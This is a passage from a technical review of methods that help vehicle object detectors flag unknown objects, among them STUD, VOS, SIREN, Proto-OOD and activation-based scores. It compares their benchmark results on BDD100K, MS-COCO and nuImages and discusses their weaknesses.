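| Gram matrices | 68.78 | 66.13 | 82.60 | 71.56 | 9.1 | 31.0 |
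| Generalized ODIN | 75.99 | 78.63 | 92.15 | 67.23 | 10.5 | 30.9 |
| CSI | 69.38 | 80.85 | 80.06 | 72.59 | 15.3 | 29.8 |
| GAN synthesis | 67.95 | 78.33 | 88.53 | 66.50 | 14.6 | 30.1 |
| STUD | 52.18 | 85.67 | 77.57 | 75.67 | 10.1 | 30.5 |

The first five methods compute their scores from an ordinary trained detector. Of these, Mahalanobis distance and Gram matrices use the detector's activations instead of its logits. The other three methods change the training. Generalized ODIN replaces the classification layer, CSI adds a task with rotated images, and GAN synthesis trains on generated images of unknown objects.

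On MS-COCO, STUD performs best, with an FPR95 10.88 points below that of Mahalanobis distance, the next-best method. It lowers mAP by half a point and adds one hour of training, a small increase compared with that of CSI or GAN synthesis.

The nuImages results are poor, and they matter more for a vehicle than the MS-COCO results. At the threshold that flags 5% of the known boxes, the detector accepts as known about 78 of every 100 boxes on unknown objects. STUD's FPR95 is only 1.45 points better than that of Mahalanobis distance, and it had a standard deviation of 3.0 points over three training runs. STUD's AUROC lead of about 3 points over CSI is more convincing because its AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.7. The MS-COCO test is probably easier because its backgrounds, as well as its objects, differ from those in BDD100K.

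STUD loses most of its advantage with a RegNetX-4.0GF backbone. Its FPR95 was 52.51% on MS-COCO and 79.75% on nuImages, compared with 52.98% and 80.00% for CSI, and 54.02% and 79.85% for Mahalanobis distance, which needs no special training. Gram matrices had a much lower FPR95 on nuImages, 63.61%, but also a lower AUROC, 67.47% against STUD's 76.55%. The baselines improved a great deal with the new backbone, while STUD hardly changed. For a detector with a backbone other than ResNet-50, the post-hoc baselines are worth running before committing to retraining.

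Du and colleagues also tested STUD with known data from Youtube-VIS, a set of videos with 40 everyday classes, mostly animals. With the ResNet-50 backbone, STUD beat CSI in FPR95 by only 0.4 points on MS-COCO but by almost 8 on nuImages. The benefit evidently depends a lot on the pairing of known and unknown data.

These figures are not comparable with those from other BDD100K tests. The energy score has an FPR95 of 78.36% here with MS-COCO, but 60.06% in *VOS*, where the BDD100K detector also had a ResNet-50 backbone. This 18-point gap, for the same score and nominally the same datasets, is larger than STUD's lead over its closest competitor.

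### How much of the gain comes from the video

To isolate the value of distillation, Du and colleagues kept BDD100K and the ResNet-50 backbone and replaced the distilled objects with simpler substitutes.

| Source of unknown objects | AUROC, MS-COCO (%) | AUROC, nuImages (%) | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random object from a reference frame | 79.61 | 70.42 | 30.3 |
| Object farthest from the known one | 83.04 | 71.38 | 30.2 |
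| Single object with middling energy | 83.60 | 71.24 | 30.3 |
| Proposals that match no labelled object | 80.94 | 72.92 | 30.0 |
| Blends of known objects at pixel level | 81.76 | 70.17 | 27.6 |
| Known objects' features plus Gaussian noise | 83.64 | 71.50 | 30.3 |
| STUD | 85.67 | 75.67 | 30.5 |

The result for Gaussian noise is the most informative because this training method needs no unknown objects. On MS-COCO, the plain energy score had an AUROC of 73.75%. Training with noisy copies of known objects raised it by 9.9 points, and distillation from video added another 2.0. On nuImages, noise added 4.4 points and video a further 4.2. Video therefore contributed about half of the total gain on the driving images in nuImages, but only about a sixth on the general photographs in MS-COCO.

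The choice of loss has a larger effect. With the same distilled objects, replacing the logistic loss with the squared hinge loss of Liu and colleagues, which needs two hand-set energy margins, lowered the AUROC to 74.32% on MS-COCO and 62.59% on nuImages. The nuImages result is worse than that of the energy score with no unknown objects in training. Fixing θ instead of learning it lowered the AUROC by 2.5 points on MS-COCO and 6 on nuImages, and treating the distilled objects as an extra "unknown" class performed worst.

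Noise with the logistic loss is therefore a sensible first experiment. It requires no reference frames, encoder or energy filter, and it provides a baseline for measuring how much the video adds.

### What happens when the settings change

The energy filter works best only within a narrow range. The table lists FPR95 for bands of the energy ranking, from the most to the least familiar proposals.

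| Proposals kept | FPR95, MS-COCO (%) | FPR95, nuImages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.23 | 83.54 |
| 0–20% | 61.41 | 82.33 |
| 20–40% | 57.73 | 82.13 |
| 40–60% | 52.18 | 77.57 |
| 60–80% | 62.29 | 85.12 |
| 80–100% | 65.86 | 88.47 |

Moving the band up by one step raises FPR95 by 10 points on MS-COCO, which is no better than using no filter. The right band depends on what the proposals contain, which changes with the objectness threshold, the label list and the kind of road. A band tuned on city videos may select mostly empty tarmac in motorway videos, so it helps to inspect the image regions that pass the filter before trusting the percentages.

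Training on the lowest band, the most familiar fifth of the proposals, gives a slightly better result than using no filter, and mAP falls only to 30.2. This is surprising because, if these proposals were mainly known objects, training on them as unknowns should do serious harm. Either the energy ranking separates known objects less cleanly than the method assumes, or the detector tolerates many known objects mislabeled as unknown.

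When STUD drew reference frames from the whole video instead of from within nine frames of the key frame, AUROC on MS-COCO fell from 85.67% to 80.35%, below the 83.64% for Gaussian noise. Du and colleagues explain that distant frames show different scenes, whose objects are too easy to tell from the known ones. Nine frames may be the wrong range for another dataset, because a car at 100 km/h travels about 8 metres in nine frames at 30 frames per second but 50 metres at 5 frames per second. The range should instead be set by distance travelled and then tested again.

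Using three reference frames instead of one raised AUROC on MS-COCO by 5.24 points, but adding more frames eventually lowered it. Du and colleagues suspect that the extra frames contribute mostly redundant features. With one frame, AUROC was about 80.4%, lower than the 83.60% from using one object with middling energy and no averaging. Averaging thus seems to hurt within a single frame and to help only when the candidates come from several frames. STUD's averaging step is therefore unlikely to help with isolated images or video with long gaps.

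The results are sensitive to the loss weight β. On nuImages, the FPR95 is 77.57% at a weight of 0.05, but 84.01% at 0.04 and 85.53% at 0.06, which is close to the 86.02% of the plain energy score. On MS-COCO, it is 63.52%, 59.52%, 52.18%, 57.37% and 55.03% as the weight increases from 0.03 to 0.07 in steps of 0.01. This uneven sequence suggests that chance differences between training runs account for several percentage points.

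These experiments also cast some doubt on the main results. They test every setting on the same MS-COCO and nuImages objects used for those results, and the reported configuration is the best one in each comparison. If Du and colleagues used these comparisons to choose the settings, performance on other unknown objects is likely to be worse. A builder needs one set of unknown objects for choosing the settings and another, with different classes, for the final test. Each setting also needs several training runs, which take about ten hours each on comparable hardware.

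### Weak points of the distilled objects

An average of a cone, a street light and a billboard matches no real object. This need not be a problem, since the detector only needs vectors in the right region of feature space, but averaging tends to make the examples easier. Suppose a cone has logits (4, 0) for "pedestrian" and "truck", and a billboard has (0, 4). Each has an energy of −4.02, so the detector is confidently wrong about both. If a single linear layer computes the logits, the equal average of the two objects has logits (2, 2) and an energy of −2.69, which makes it a weaker example of a confident mistake. In general, with such a layer, the energy of an average is at least as high as the average of the energies.

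Averaging also reduces variety. If 60 candidates have similar distances to the car, their weights are nearly equal and the result is close to the mean of all 60, whichever car the procedure started from. This would weaken Du and colleagues' argument that combining several objects captures a more diverse distribution than using single ones. The better results with three frames support the method as a whole, but they don't show that diversity is the reason.

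Known objects can enter the mix because the filter keeps a fixed share of the proposals, whatever the frame contains. In a traffic jam, 70 of 100 proposals might lie on cars. If these have the lowest energies, every proposal between the 40th and 60th percentiles lies on a car. The distance step does little to prevent this, since it compares candidates with one known object at a time. A pedestrian in a reference frame differs greatly from the car in the key frame and so gets a large weight in the car's "unknown" counterpart.

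The small drop in mAP, from 31.0 to 30.5, suggests that such contamination did limited damage on BDD100K. It could do more damage to a rare class such as "rider", where a few bad examples matter more, and the mean over eight classes might not show it. STUD's filter relies on energy alone. Where the reference frames have labels for known objects, a builder could also remove every proposal that overlaps a labeled box before ranking the rest.

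The energies the filter uses also change during training. Du and colleagues see this as an advantage because better distilled objects improve the energies, which in turn improves the selection. The same loop could also reinforce a mistake. If a snow-covered car starts out with middling energy, the filter may select it as an unknown object, and the loss then raises its energy further.

Many proposals contain no distinct object, which can harm training. *Unsupervised Recognition of Unknown Objects for Open-World Object Detection* (2023) trained a Faster R-CNN on automatically generated boxes as labels for unknown objects. Most of the boxes were inaccurate, and using them unfiltered harmed detection of both known and unknown objects. Adding a module that picked out the real objects raised mAP on known classes by 2.5 or 3.6 points, depending on the source of the boxes. STUD uses its candidates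 less directly, by averaging them, but it has no comparable check that a candidate is an object.

Finally, ordinary driving footage contains thousands of billboards and trees but few deer or fallen ladders, so STUD has to generalise from common roadside objects to rare hazards. STUD also takes its candidates from the detector's own proposals. The detector's first stage learns to give unlabelled objects low objectness scores, so some of the most useful examples may never reach the energy filter.

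### Later work

Little later work retests or extends STUD. The main retest is in *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection* (Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a competing method that generates artificial feature vectors. Kumar and colleagues apparently retrained STUD on Youtube-VIS with a ResNet-50 backbone, and they report an FPR95 of 83.93% on MS-COCO, compared with the original 79.82% (standard deviation 0.2). AUROC was a point lower, at 74.54%. The 4-point difference in FPR95 is far larger than the original variation between runs, which fits the sensitivity to settings.

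Kumar and colleagues also argue that STUD's candidates may lie too far from the boundary between known and unknown objects to train it well. The ablations partly support this, since objects from distant frames and with high energy gave worse results. On BDD100K with nuImages, their method had an FPR95 of 76.68% against STUD's 79.75%, and it trained in 2.7 hours instead of 11 on the same hardware. However, its mAP was also higher, at 36.2 against 32.3, and a different source of unknown examples is unlikely to explain such a large improvement on known objects. Something else in the training probably differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unknown examples.

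Du's own research moved away from video. Du's doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), cites STUD but has no chapter on it. It concentrates on synthetic examples and on unlabelled data, both images and language model output. One chapter addresses the problem of known objects in the mix, treating unlabelled data from deployment as a mixture in which an unknown share π comes from unknown classes and the rest from known ones. The method, SAL, first separates out likely unknown examples and then trains a classifier on them. Du provides theoretical guarantees for both steps, but the experiments classify whole images, so they don't show how well the method would work on boxes from a street scene.

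*Video Instance Segmentation in an Open-World* (2023), the most similar work that still uses video, outlines objects and follows them through a clip. It computes an objectness map from several frames, ranks the unlabelled candidates by their scores on this map, and trains on the highest-ranked ones as unknown objects and the rest as background. Each unknown example corresponds to one candidate in the video, which avoids the problems of averaging. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022) applies much the same idea to still images by labelling objects found in the background as unknown.

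Other methods find objects in video by their motion, a cue that STUD does not use. *MOD-UV* (2024) learns from unlabelled driving videos to detect things that move by themselves, such as vehicles and pedestrians. It therefore does not cover cones or fallen cargo, and its initial motion step misses distant objects because they move too few pixels. *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (2026) trains general-purpose backbones on a far larger scale, using 195 million automatically labelled frames from 7,163 hours of driving and other video. It tests them on tasks such as depth estimation and route planning, but not on recognising unknown objects.

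*Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* (2026) uses a more direct alternative to STUD's energy filter that needs only one image. It runs the detector on two altered views of the image and compares the class logits for each region. A region becomes a candidate unknown object if it looks enough like an object but the two sets of logits disagree. This method tests each region explicitly instead of selecting a fixed fifth of every frame, so cars in a traffic jam would not automatically be treated as unknown objects.

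## Training on synthetic features and shaping the feature space

STUD needs video in which neighbouring frames show the same stretch of road. A developer with only isolated images can instead generate feature vectors for unknown objects from those of known objects, and train the detector against them. Another approach trains the detector, without generated vectors, to pack each known class into a small region of the feature space, so that an unknown object is more likely to fall outside all of the regions. Both approaches require retraining, but neither needs images of unknown objects.

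### Sampling from the edge of each class

Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) assumes that the feature vectors of each known class follow a Gaussian distribution. The features of an unknown object that the detector might mistake for a car should then lie near the sparse edge of the car distribution, so Du and colleagues sample their synthetic vectors from there.

1. The detector trains normally for the first two thirds of the iterations, until its feature vectors separate the classes reasonably well.
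2. VOS keeps recent feature vectors of each class in a queue, 300 per class for BDD100K. From these it computes the mean μₖ of each class k and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the activations vary around the class means.
3. For each class, VOS draws 10,000 vectors from the Gaussian and keeps the one with the lowest density.
4. The final layer computes logits for the kept vectors. Training then applies the same logistic loss on energy as in STUD.

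VOS repeats steps 2 to 4 for the rest of the training, so the synthetic vectors follow the features as they change. The density of a vector h under class k is proportional to

exp(−d²/2), where d² = (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

Here d is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance of a draw from the class mean in units of the spread. The least likely draw has the largest d.

Suppose there are only two activations. The car distribution is centred at (10, 6) and the pedestrian distribution at (6, 10), each with a spread of 1 in every direction. Among 10,000 points drawn from the car distribution, the farthest typically lies about 4.4 from the centre, at a density about 15,000 times lower than the peak. The table compares an ordinary draw with two that VOS might keep.

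| Draw from the car distribution | d² to car | d² to pedestrian | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 6) | 1 | 41 | None, an ordinary car |
| (6.9, 2.9) | 19.2 | 51.2 | Good example of an unknown object |
| (6.9, 9.1) | 19.2 | 1.6 | Harmful, a typical pedestrian |

A deer at (7, 3) is close to the second draw, so training against that draw raises the deer's energy. The third draw trains the detector to reject pedestrians.

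A real feature vector, however, has 1,024 activations. Nearly every draw from a Gaussian with that many dimensions lies about 32 from the centre, and the least likely of 10,000 draws lies only about 35 away. If the features were Gaussian, the "edge" would hardly differ from the rest of the class. VOS probably benefits from the mismatch between the Gaussian and the real features. For example, the activations in this layer are normally never negative, but a Gaussian draw can include negative values. The covariance matrix is also a rough estimate, with about 525,000 distinct entries computed from at most 3,000 vectors.

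### VOS on BDD100K, and against noise and generated images

The BDD100K detector for VOS has ten known classes, the eight used in STUD plus traffic lights and traffic signs. The unknown objects come from MS-COCO and OpenImages. All rows except the last use a ResNet-50 backbone.

| Method | FPR95, MS-COCO / OpenImages (%) | AUROC, MS-COCO / OpenImages (%) | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 60.06 / 54.97 | 77.48 / 79.60 | 31.2 |
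| GAN synthesis | 57.03 / 50.61 | 78.82 / 81.25 | 31.4 |
| CSI | 47.10 / 37.06 | 84.09 / 87.99 | 30.6 |
| VOS | 44.27 / 35.54 | 86.87 / 88.52 | 31.3 |
| VOS, RegNetX-4.0GF backbone | 36.61 / 27.24 | 89.08 / 92.13 | 32.5 |

VOS lowers FPR95 by 16 to 19 points compared with the energy score, without reducing mAP. Its lead over CSI is much less certain, at 2.8 and 1.5 points with standard deviations of 2.0 and 1.7 over three runs. The RegNetX row has no baselines for comparison. In STUD's tests, the baselines improved greatly with that backbone, so the lower figures may be only partly due to VOS.

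To compare sources of unknown examples, Du and colleagues switched to Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 labelled classes. The unknown objects came from MS-COCO.

| Source of unknown examples | AUROC (%) | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 83.69 | 48.7 |
| Images from a GAN, a generator trained to produce realistic pictures | 83.67 | 48.5 |
| Known objects' features plus Gaussian noise | 68.02 | 48.7 |
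| Pure Gaussian noise as features | 85.98 | 48.5 |
| Proposals with a high background probability | 77.26 | 48.5 |
| VOS | 88.70 | 48.9 |

GAN images produced no gain. Pure noise produced nearly half of VOS's gain, even though it doesn't depend on where the known classes lie. Training on real photographs of unknown objects from OpenImages reached 90.18%, only 1.5 points more than VOS.

Adding noise to the known objects' features seriously hurt performance here but improved it in STUD's tests on BDD100K. The amount of noise may explain the difference, since a car's features still represent a car after slight noise is added. Noise is an easy first experiment, but it should therefore be tested at several strengths.

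### Generating features without the Gaussian

Kumar and colleagues discarded draws like the third one in the example, which is unlikely for a car but typical of a pedestrian. This lowered VOS's FPR95 on Pascal VOC from 48.22% to 45.59% with MS-COCO, and from 52.74% to 47.96% with OpenImages, but it also increased the training time from 2.4 to 7.4 hours.

Their own method, flow feature synthesis (FFS), avoids the problem by modelling all known classes together. It uses a normalising flow, an invertible network f that converts feature vectors into vectors z with a standard Gaussian distribution. The density of a feature vector follows from that of its converted form:

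p(h) = p(z) · |det J|, where z = f(h)

J is the matrix of derivatives of f, and its determinant accounts for how much f stretches or compresses the space. FFS draws random values of z, runs the network backwards to get feature vectors, and keeps the least likely one. This vector is unlikely under the known classes taken together, and the classes can have any shape the flow can learn. After 2.2 hours of training, FPR95 was 44.15% with MS-COCO and 45.08% with OpenImages. On MS-COCO, discarding the bad draws alone achieved about two thirds of the improvement over VOS.

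*Deep Feature Deblurring Diffusion for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects* (Wu, Chen and Deng, 2023) makes unknown examples by blurring known ones. It applies a Gaussian blur to the backbone's feature map five times and crops the proposals from the result. A blurred car keeps its rough layout but loses the details that identify it as a car. A second network learns to restore the lost detail, and the detector is trained to classify the restored features the same way as the originals. The detector also takes the difference between the sharp and blurred maps as input, including at test time.

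On BDD100K, this lowered VOS's FPR95 from 44.27% to 30.71% with MS-COCO and from 35.54% to 22.67% with OpenImages, with mAP at 31.4. Blurring alone accounts for 4.2 points of the 13.6-point reduction on MS-COCO. The rest comes from the restored features and the extra input, which change the detector. Replacing the blur with noise gave an FPR95 of 50.63%, worse than VOS. Halving the final blur width raised FPR95 from 30.71% to 36.65%. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of blur width on the same MS-COCO objects as the main result, so 30.71% may be somewhat optimistic.

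Later generators also drop the Gaussian assumption. NPOS, as described in Lu and colleagues' survey, uses distances between neighbouring examples to find those at the edge of the known data, then samples around them. *Modulated Phase Diffusor* (Wu and Deng, 2024) synthesises features by modifying their phase in the frequency domain. *Dream-Box* (Isaac-Medina and Breckon, 2025) instead paints unknown objects into the training images, but it did worse than VOS and FFS on Pascal VOC, with an FPR95 of 59.37%.

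### SIREN and compact classes on a sphere

SIREN, published in 2022 and described at length in Du's thesis, changes the features of known objects without generating synthetic unknowns. A small added network reduces each feature vector to 64 entries for BDD100K and scales it to length 1. The resulting vector r lies on a sphere, so only its direction matters. An unknown object can no longer look familiar merely because its activations are large, but any information in the size of the activations is also lost.

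SIREN models each class on this sphere with a von Mises-Fisher distribution, roughly the counterpart of a Gaussian for directions:

p(r) = Z(κ) · exp(κ μ · r)

The prototype μ is the central direction of the class, and μ · r is the cosine of the angle between μ and the object's vector r. The concentration κ sets how tightly the class clusters around μ, and at κ = 0 the class is spread evenly over the sphere. Z(κ) makes the total probability equal 1. During training, each prototype is a moving average of its class's vectors, and the network learns a separate κ for each class.

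For an object of class y, SIREN adds this term to the detection loss:

L = −log [ Z(κᵧ) exp(κᵧ μᵧ · r) / Σⱼ Z(κⱼ) exp(κⱼ μⱼ · r) ]

The term is small when the object fits its own class much better than the others. At test time, the detector can use either of two familiarity scores. The density score is the highest value of p(r) over all classes. The nearest-neighbour score uses the distance to the tenth-nearest training object on the sphere and makes no assumption about the shape of the classes.

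On a circle, the simplest such sphere, three classes might have prototypes at 0°, 120° and 240°, each with κ = 10. A car 10° from its prototype then has a density about 130 times that of a deer at 60°, midway between the car and pedestrian prototypes. If all the training objects lie within 15° of their prototypes, the deer is at least 0.77 from any of them, while the car has neighbours at almost zero distance.

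Du tested SIREN on Deformable DETR trained on BDD100K.

| Method | FPR95, MS-COCO / OpenImages (%) | AUROC, MS-COCO / OpenImages (%) | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, ordinary training | 64.75 / 61.13 | 80.90 / 79.64 | 31.3 |
| VOS | 76.44 / 72.58 | 77.33 / 76.62 | 31.0 |
| SIREN, density score | 67.54 / 66.31 | 80.06 / 79.77 | 31.3 |
| SIREN, nearest neighbours | 53.97 / 47.28 | 86.56 / 89.00 | 31.3 |

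With the same nearest-neighbour score, SIREN's training lowers FPR95 by 11 to 14 points. The density score does no better than nearest neighbours on an ordinary detector, so the von Mises-Fisher distribution seems more useful for training than for testing. One likely reason is that the loss compares classes with each other, so it can be low when a car's features are far from the other prototypes, even if they aren't close to the car prototype. CIDER, a later method for whole images that Lu and colleagues describe, explicitly pushes each class to be compact and the prototypes to be far apart.

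To compute the better score, the vehicle must store the training vectors and search them for every box. A million vectors of 64 numbers take up 256 MB at four bytes per number.

### Proto-OOD, which does both

*Proto-OOD* (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) combines compact classes with synthetic examples in RT-DETR, another transformer-based detector. A contrastive loss pulls objects of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, and a moving average gives each class a prototype. The method makes each synthetic unknown by adding a weighted mix of all the prototypes to a known object's vector, with more weight on the prototypes least like the object. A small network then learns to distinguish matching pairs of object and prototype from pairs that contain a synthetic example. At test time, the score combines this network's output with the cosine similarity.

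Proto-OOD has an FPR95 of 19.78% on BDD100K with MS-COCO and 15.61% with OpenImages. Both figures are far lower than those for VOS, but Chen and colleagues also changed the test by keeping only as many boxes in each known image as there are labelled objects, which removes many spurious boxes. On Pascal VOC with MS-COCO, this change alone lowered VOS's FPR95 from 47.53% to 35.64%, while Proto-OOD's was 30.98%. Under the same rule, SIREN with the density score had a slightly higher AUROC than Proto-OOD, at 90.95% against 90.23%. Chen and colleagues give no such comparison for BDD100K.

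Their ablation is a rare comparison, within one method, of tightening the feature space and adding synthetic examples. The baseline used only background features as unknown examples. The contrastive loss lowered its FPR95 on Pascal VOC by 3.8 points, and the synthetic examples lowered it by a further 0.9, which is well within the standard deviation of 2.5 points.

### Adding examples or tightening classes

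Synthetic vectors work well only if the model of the known classes fits the detector's features. Deformable DETR's features have irregular shapes that a Gaussian describes poorly. On Pascal VOC, VOS had an AUROC of 54.40% with this detector, which is close to chance, and 88.70% with Faster R-CNN. The same weakness can appear in image classifiers. In Du's tests on 100 ImageNet classes, VOS had an average FPR95 of 49.02%, no better than the plain energy score at 48.68%, while NPOS had 44.00%.

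The energy at a midpoint is at least the average of the energies at the two ends, which makes STUD's averaged examples easier but also limits what VOS can learn. The centre of the car distribution lies midway between opposite points on its edge, so at least one of the two points must have an energy as low as that of a typical car. A single energy threshold therefore cannot reject the whole edge and still accept typical cars. VOS passes the energy through a small network that could learn to reject unusually low energies too, but a distance to the known objects encloses a class on all sides without needing that network.

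Training on examples from the edge of the known classes also assumes that the important unknown objects lie near that edge. This is plausible for a deer that resembles a pedestrian, but less so for a mattress. Distance from the known classes did matter in the experiments. FFS got worse when it picked its vectors from too large a pool of candidates, because the least likely ones were too far from the known classes. The objects painted by Isaac-Medina and Breckon worked best when they were neither too similar to the originals nor unrecognisable.

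Tightening class clusters assumes instead that unknown objects stay outside them. SIREN trains without examples of unknown objects, so it can map a deer into the middle of the "pedestrian" cluster if the two share the features that distinguish pedestrians from cars. The density score can also flag known objects as unknown. A varied class such as "rider" has a low concentration, so even its typical members have a low density, and a single threshold will flag them more often than cars.

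On Pascal VOC with Faster R-CNN, SIREN took 2.1 hours to train, the same as ordinary training, while VOS took 4.3. In the same setup, SIREN with nearest neighbours matched VOS on MS-COCO, with an FPR95 of 47.45% against 47.53%. For a transformer-based detector, SIREN is clearly the safer of the two. For Faster R-CNN, feature deblurring has the best published BDD100K results of the generators described here, but it requires changes to the detector that also run in the vehicle.

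The BDD100K results for VOS, SIREN, deblurring and Proto-OOD all use unknown objects from general photographs. The exception is FFS, whose BDD100K result uses driving scenes from nuImages and was only a little better than STUD's.

When these methods fail, mAP often barely changes. The failed VOS detector based on Deformable DETR had an mAP of 60.3 on Pascal VOC, compared with 60.6 for the ordinary one. In another test, keeping the four least likely draws per class instead of one raised VOS's FPR95 from 54.69% to 69.72%, while mAP changed by at most 0.1. mAP dropped sharply only when the loss weight was badly wrong. Using 0.5 instead of 0.1 cut mAP to 36.4 and raised FPR95 to 99.33%.

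Du and colleagues tuned these settings on known images with added speckle noise, so they did not use the real test objects for tuning. A builder can do the same or, better, set aside some real unknown objects from the road for tuning. It also helps to compare the energies of the synthetic vectors during training with those of known objects held out of training. If the two separate almost at once, the synthetic vectors are probably too easy to distinguish for the detector to learn much from them. If they never separate, the vectors probably overlap with known classes, and the false-alarm rate for each class should show which ones are affected.

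## Detecting unknown objects from the network's activations

Training on synthetic features or compact classes changes the detector. A builder who cannot retrain it can still use the many activations the network computes for each box, as well as the logits. The final layer of a Faster R-CNN turns 1,024 activations into nine logits, so the activations can change in at least 1,015 independent directions without altering any logit. If a deer differs from a pedestrian only in those directions, a score computed from the activations can separate the two, but no score computed from the logits can.

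Suppose a detector has only two activations, one for upright shapes and one for fine texture. Cars average (2, 4) and pedestrians (8, 4). Texture doesn't help separate these classes, so the final layer ignores it and computes the pedestrian logit as upright − 5 and the car logit as 5 − upright. A deer at (8, 8) therefore gets the same logits as an average pedestrian (3 and −3), and so the same MSP (0.998) and energy (−3.00), even though its texture activation is twice that of an average car or pedestrian.

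The network can discard texture details before it computes the logits, so the amount of texture information a method can use depends on which layer it reads.

### Recording the activations of each box

In a two-stage detector, the second stage computes a separate feature vector for every proposal, so recording takes little extra code.

1. Save the chosen layer's output for every proposal, together with the proposal's index.
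2. After the detector has applied its confidence threshold and removed duplicates, use the index to keep the vectors of the remaining boxes.
3. Do the same on the training images and store the vectors, or a summary of them, by predicted class.
4. In operation, compare each new vector with the stored data.

The vector describes the proposal, not the final box, whose edges the detector adjusts separately. If the detector outputs two boxes from one proposal, one labelled "pedestrian" and the other "rider", both have the same vector.

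Methods also differ in which training boxes they keep. Lee and colleagues use every box the detector draws, while Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Objects Using Neuron Activation Patterns*, keep only boxes that overlap enough with a labelled object and have the correct predicted class. The stricter rule needs labels, but it prevents a cone that the detector mistook for a pedestrian from entering the data as an example of a pedestrian.

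Many one-stage detectors have no activation vector specific to a single box. RetinaNet and FCOS, for example, apply the same convolutional layers across the whole feature map and predict boxes at every grid cell. If a cell predicts a tall box for a pedestrian and a wide one for the car behind, both come from the same activations. Montoya and colleagues had a similar problem with YOLOv8, which has no final fully connected layer and no hidden features that they could link directly to one predicted object.

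Olber and colleagues give each box the activations at its grid cell, even if several boxes then share them. For detectors without proposals, Lee and colleagues pool the backbone's feature map inside the final box. In *BAM*, Wu, He and colleagues (2024) suggest building a separate monitor for every cell, although rarely occupied cells would then have few training examples. In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues instead judge the whole frame at once, because different units respond to a pedestrian as the pedestrian moves across the image.

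### Distance to the known objects

The Mahalanobis score of a feature vector h is the squared distance d² from VOS, measured to the nearest class mean:

M(h) = minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

As in VOS, μₖ is the mean of class k, and all classes share the covariance matrix Σ:

Σ = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ(i)) (hᵢ − μ(i))ᵀ

The sum runs over the N training boxes, and μ(i) is the mean of box i's class. A higher M means a less familiar object. The score comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), where the method also perturbs the input slightly and combines several layers. The simpler version that Lee and colleagues tested on boxes uses only the last layer before the logits.

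In the two-activation example, suppose the known objects have a spread of 2 in the upright activation and 1 in the texture activation.

| Box | Activations | Ordinary distance to the pedestrian mean | M | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pedestrian | (8, 4) | 0 | 0 | −3.00 |
| Unusual pedestrian | (12, 4) | 4 | 4 | −7.00 |
| Deer | (8, 8) | 4 | 16 | −3.00 |

The unusual pedestrian and the deer are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean. The Mahalanobis score separates them because known objects vary more in the upright activation than in texture. If the features are Gaussian, a threshold of about 6 accepts 95% of pedestrians and flags the deer.

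The nearest-neighbour score, which SIREN computes on its sphere, also works on ordinary feature vectors. It is the distance to the k-th closest training vector:

Dₖ(h) = ‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖

Implementations often scale all vectors to length 1 first. Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022) got their best nearest-neighbour results in *SAFE* with k = 100. A k above 1 prevents a single odd training box from making an unknown object look familiar.

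Now suppose that pedestrians form two groups, one around (8, 1) and one around (8, 7). Their mean is still (8, 4), although no pedestrian lies there. A deer at (8, 4) has a Mahalanobis score of 0, which rates it as familiar as possible, even though the nearest pedestrians are about 3 units away.

This flexibility requires more storage. The Mahalanobis score uses the class means and a matrix of about a million numbers, which takes up roughly 4 MB, and computing the score takes about a million multiplications per box. The nearest-neighbour method uses the training vectors themselves. The 10,000 BDD100K training images that Lee and colleagues used yield roughly 200,000 boxes, which would take up 0.8 GB with 1,024 activations each, and an exact search compares every new box with all of them. Storing a random subset reduces both storage and computation.

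On BDD100K with unknown objects from MS-COCO, Lee and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 57% for Mahalanobis, 43% for nearest neighbours and 60% for energy. With unknown objects from OpenImages, the figures were 59%, 39% and 56%. On MS-COCO, Mahalanobis had an AUROC of 88%, against 77% for energy, so it more often ranks a known box and an unknown box in the right order. Its FPR95 is poor because some known boxes lie far from every class mean, and a threshold that accepts 95% of known boxes must be loose enough to include many of them.

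The Mahalanobis score's performance depends heavily on the detector and the data. Its FPR95 was 97% with everyday photographs from Pascal VOC as known data. On BDD100K with MS-COCO, Lee and colleagues measured 71% on Deformable DETR, while Montoya and colleagues measured only 5% on RT-DETR. Both detectors are transformer-based, so the general type of detector does not predict how well the score will work.

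Inaccurate boxes are a typical cause of failure. When Lee and colleagues randomly shifted each edge by up to a quarter of the box's width or height, AUROC on BDD100K fell by more than 15 points for the Mahalanobis score and by about 5 for nearest neighbours. Fully connected layers have separate weights for each position inside the box, so moving the box changes the activations even though the object stays the same. PLUM, Lee and colleagues' own version of the Mahalanobis score, uses activations from an earlier layer, and its AUROC fell by at most 0.3 points.

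They also checked whether a score responds to the object or to the kind of photograph. For each detected box, they scored an empty box of the same size elsewhere in the image. A score that depends only on the object should have an AUROC of 50% on these empty boxes. Mahalanobis differed from 50% by 14 points with MS-COCO and 27 with OpenImages, and nearest neighbours by 8 and 4. Some of Mahalanobis's apparent success therefore probably comes from distinguishing driving footage from general photographs.

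Better ranking did little to increase the number of unknown objects found. On Montoya and colleagues' cleaned-up MS-COCO images, a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K found and flagged 3.1% of the labelled unknown objects using Mahalanobis distance, 3.2% using nearest neighbours and 3.0% using the energy score.

### Editing the activations with ReAct and ASH

ReAct and ASH change the feature vector, then compute the energy score from the new logits. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) noticed that unknown images tend to produce a few very large activations in an image classifier, while known images produce more even ones. One possible explanation is batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the mean and variance of the training data and can produce abnormally large values for unknown images with different statistics. Large activations can produce large logits, which make an unknown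 object look like a known one.

ReAct clips every activation at a ceiling c:

h′ = min(h, c)

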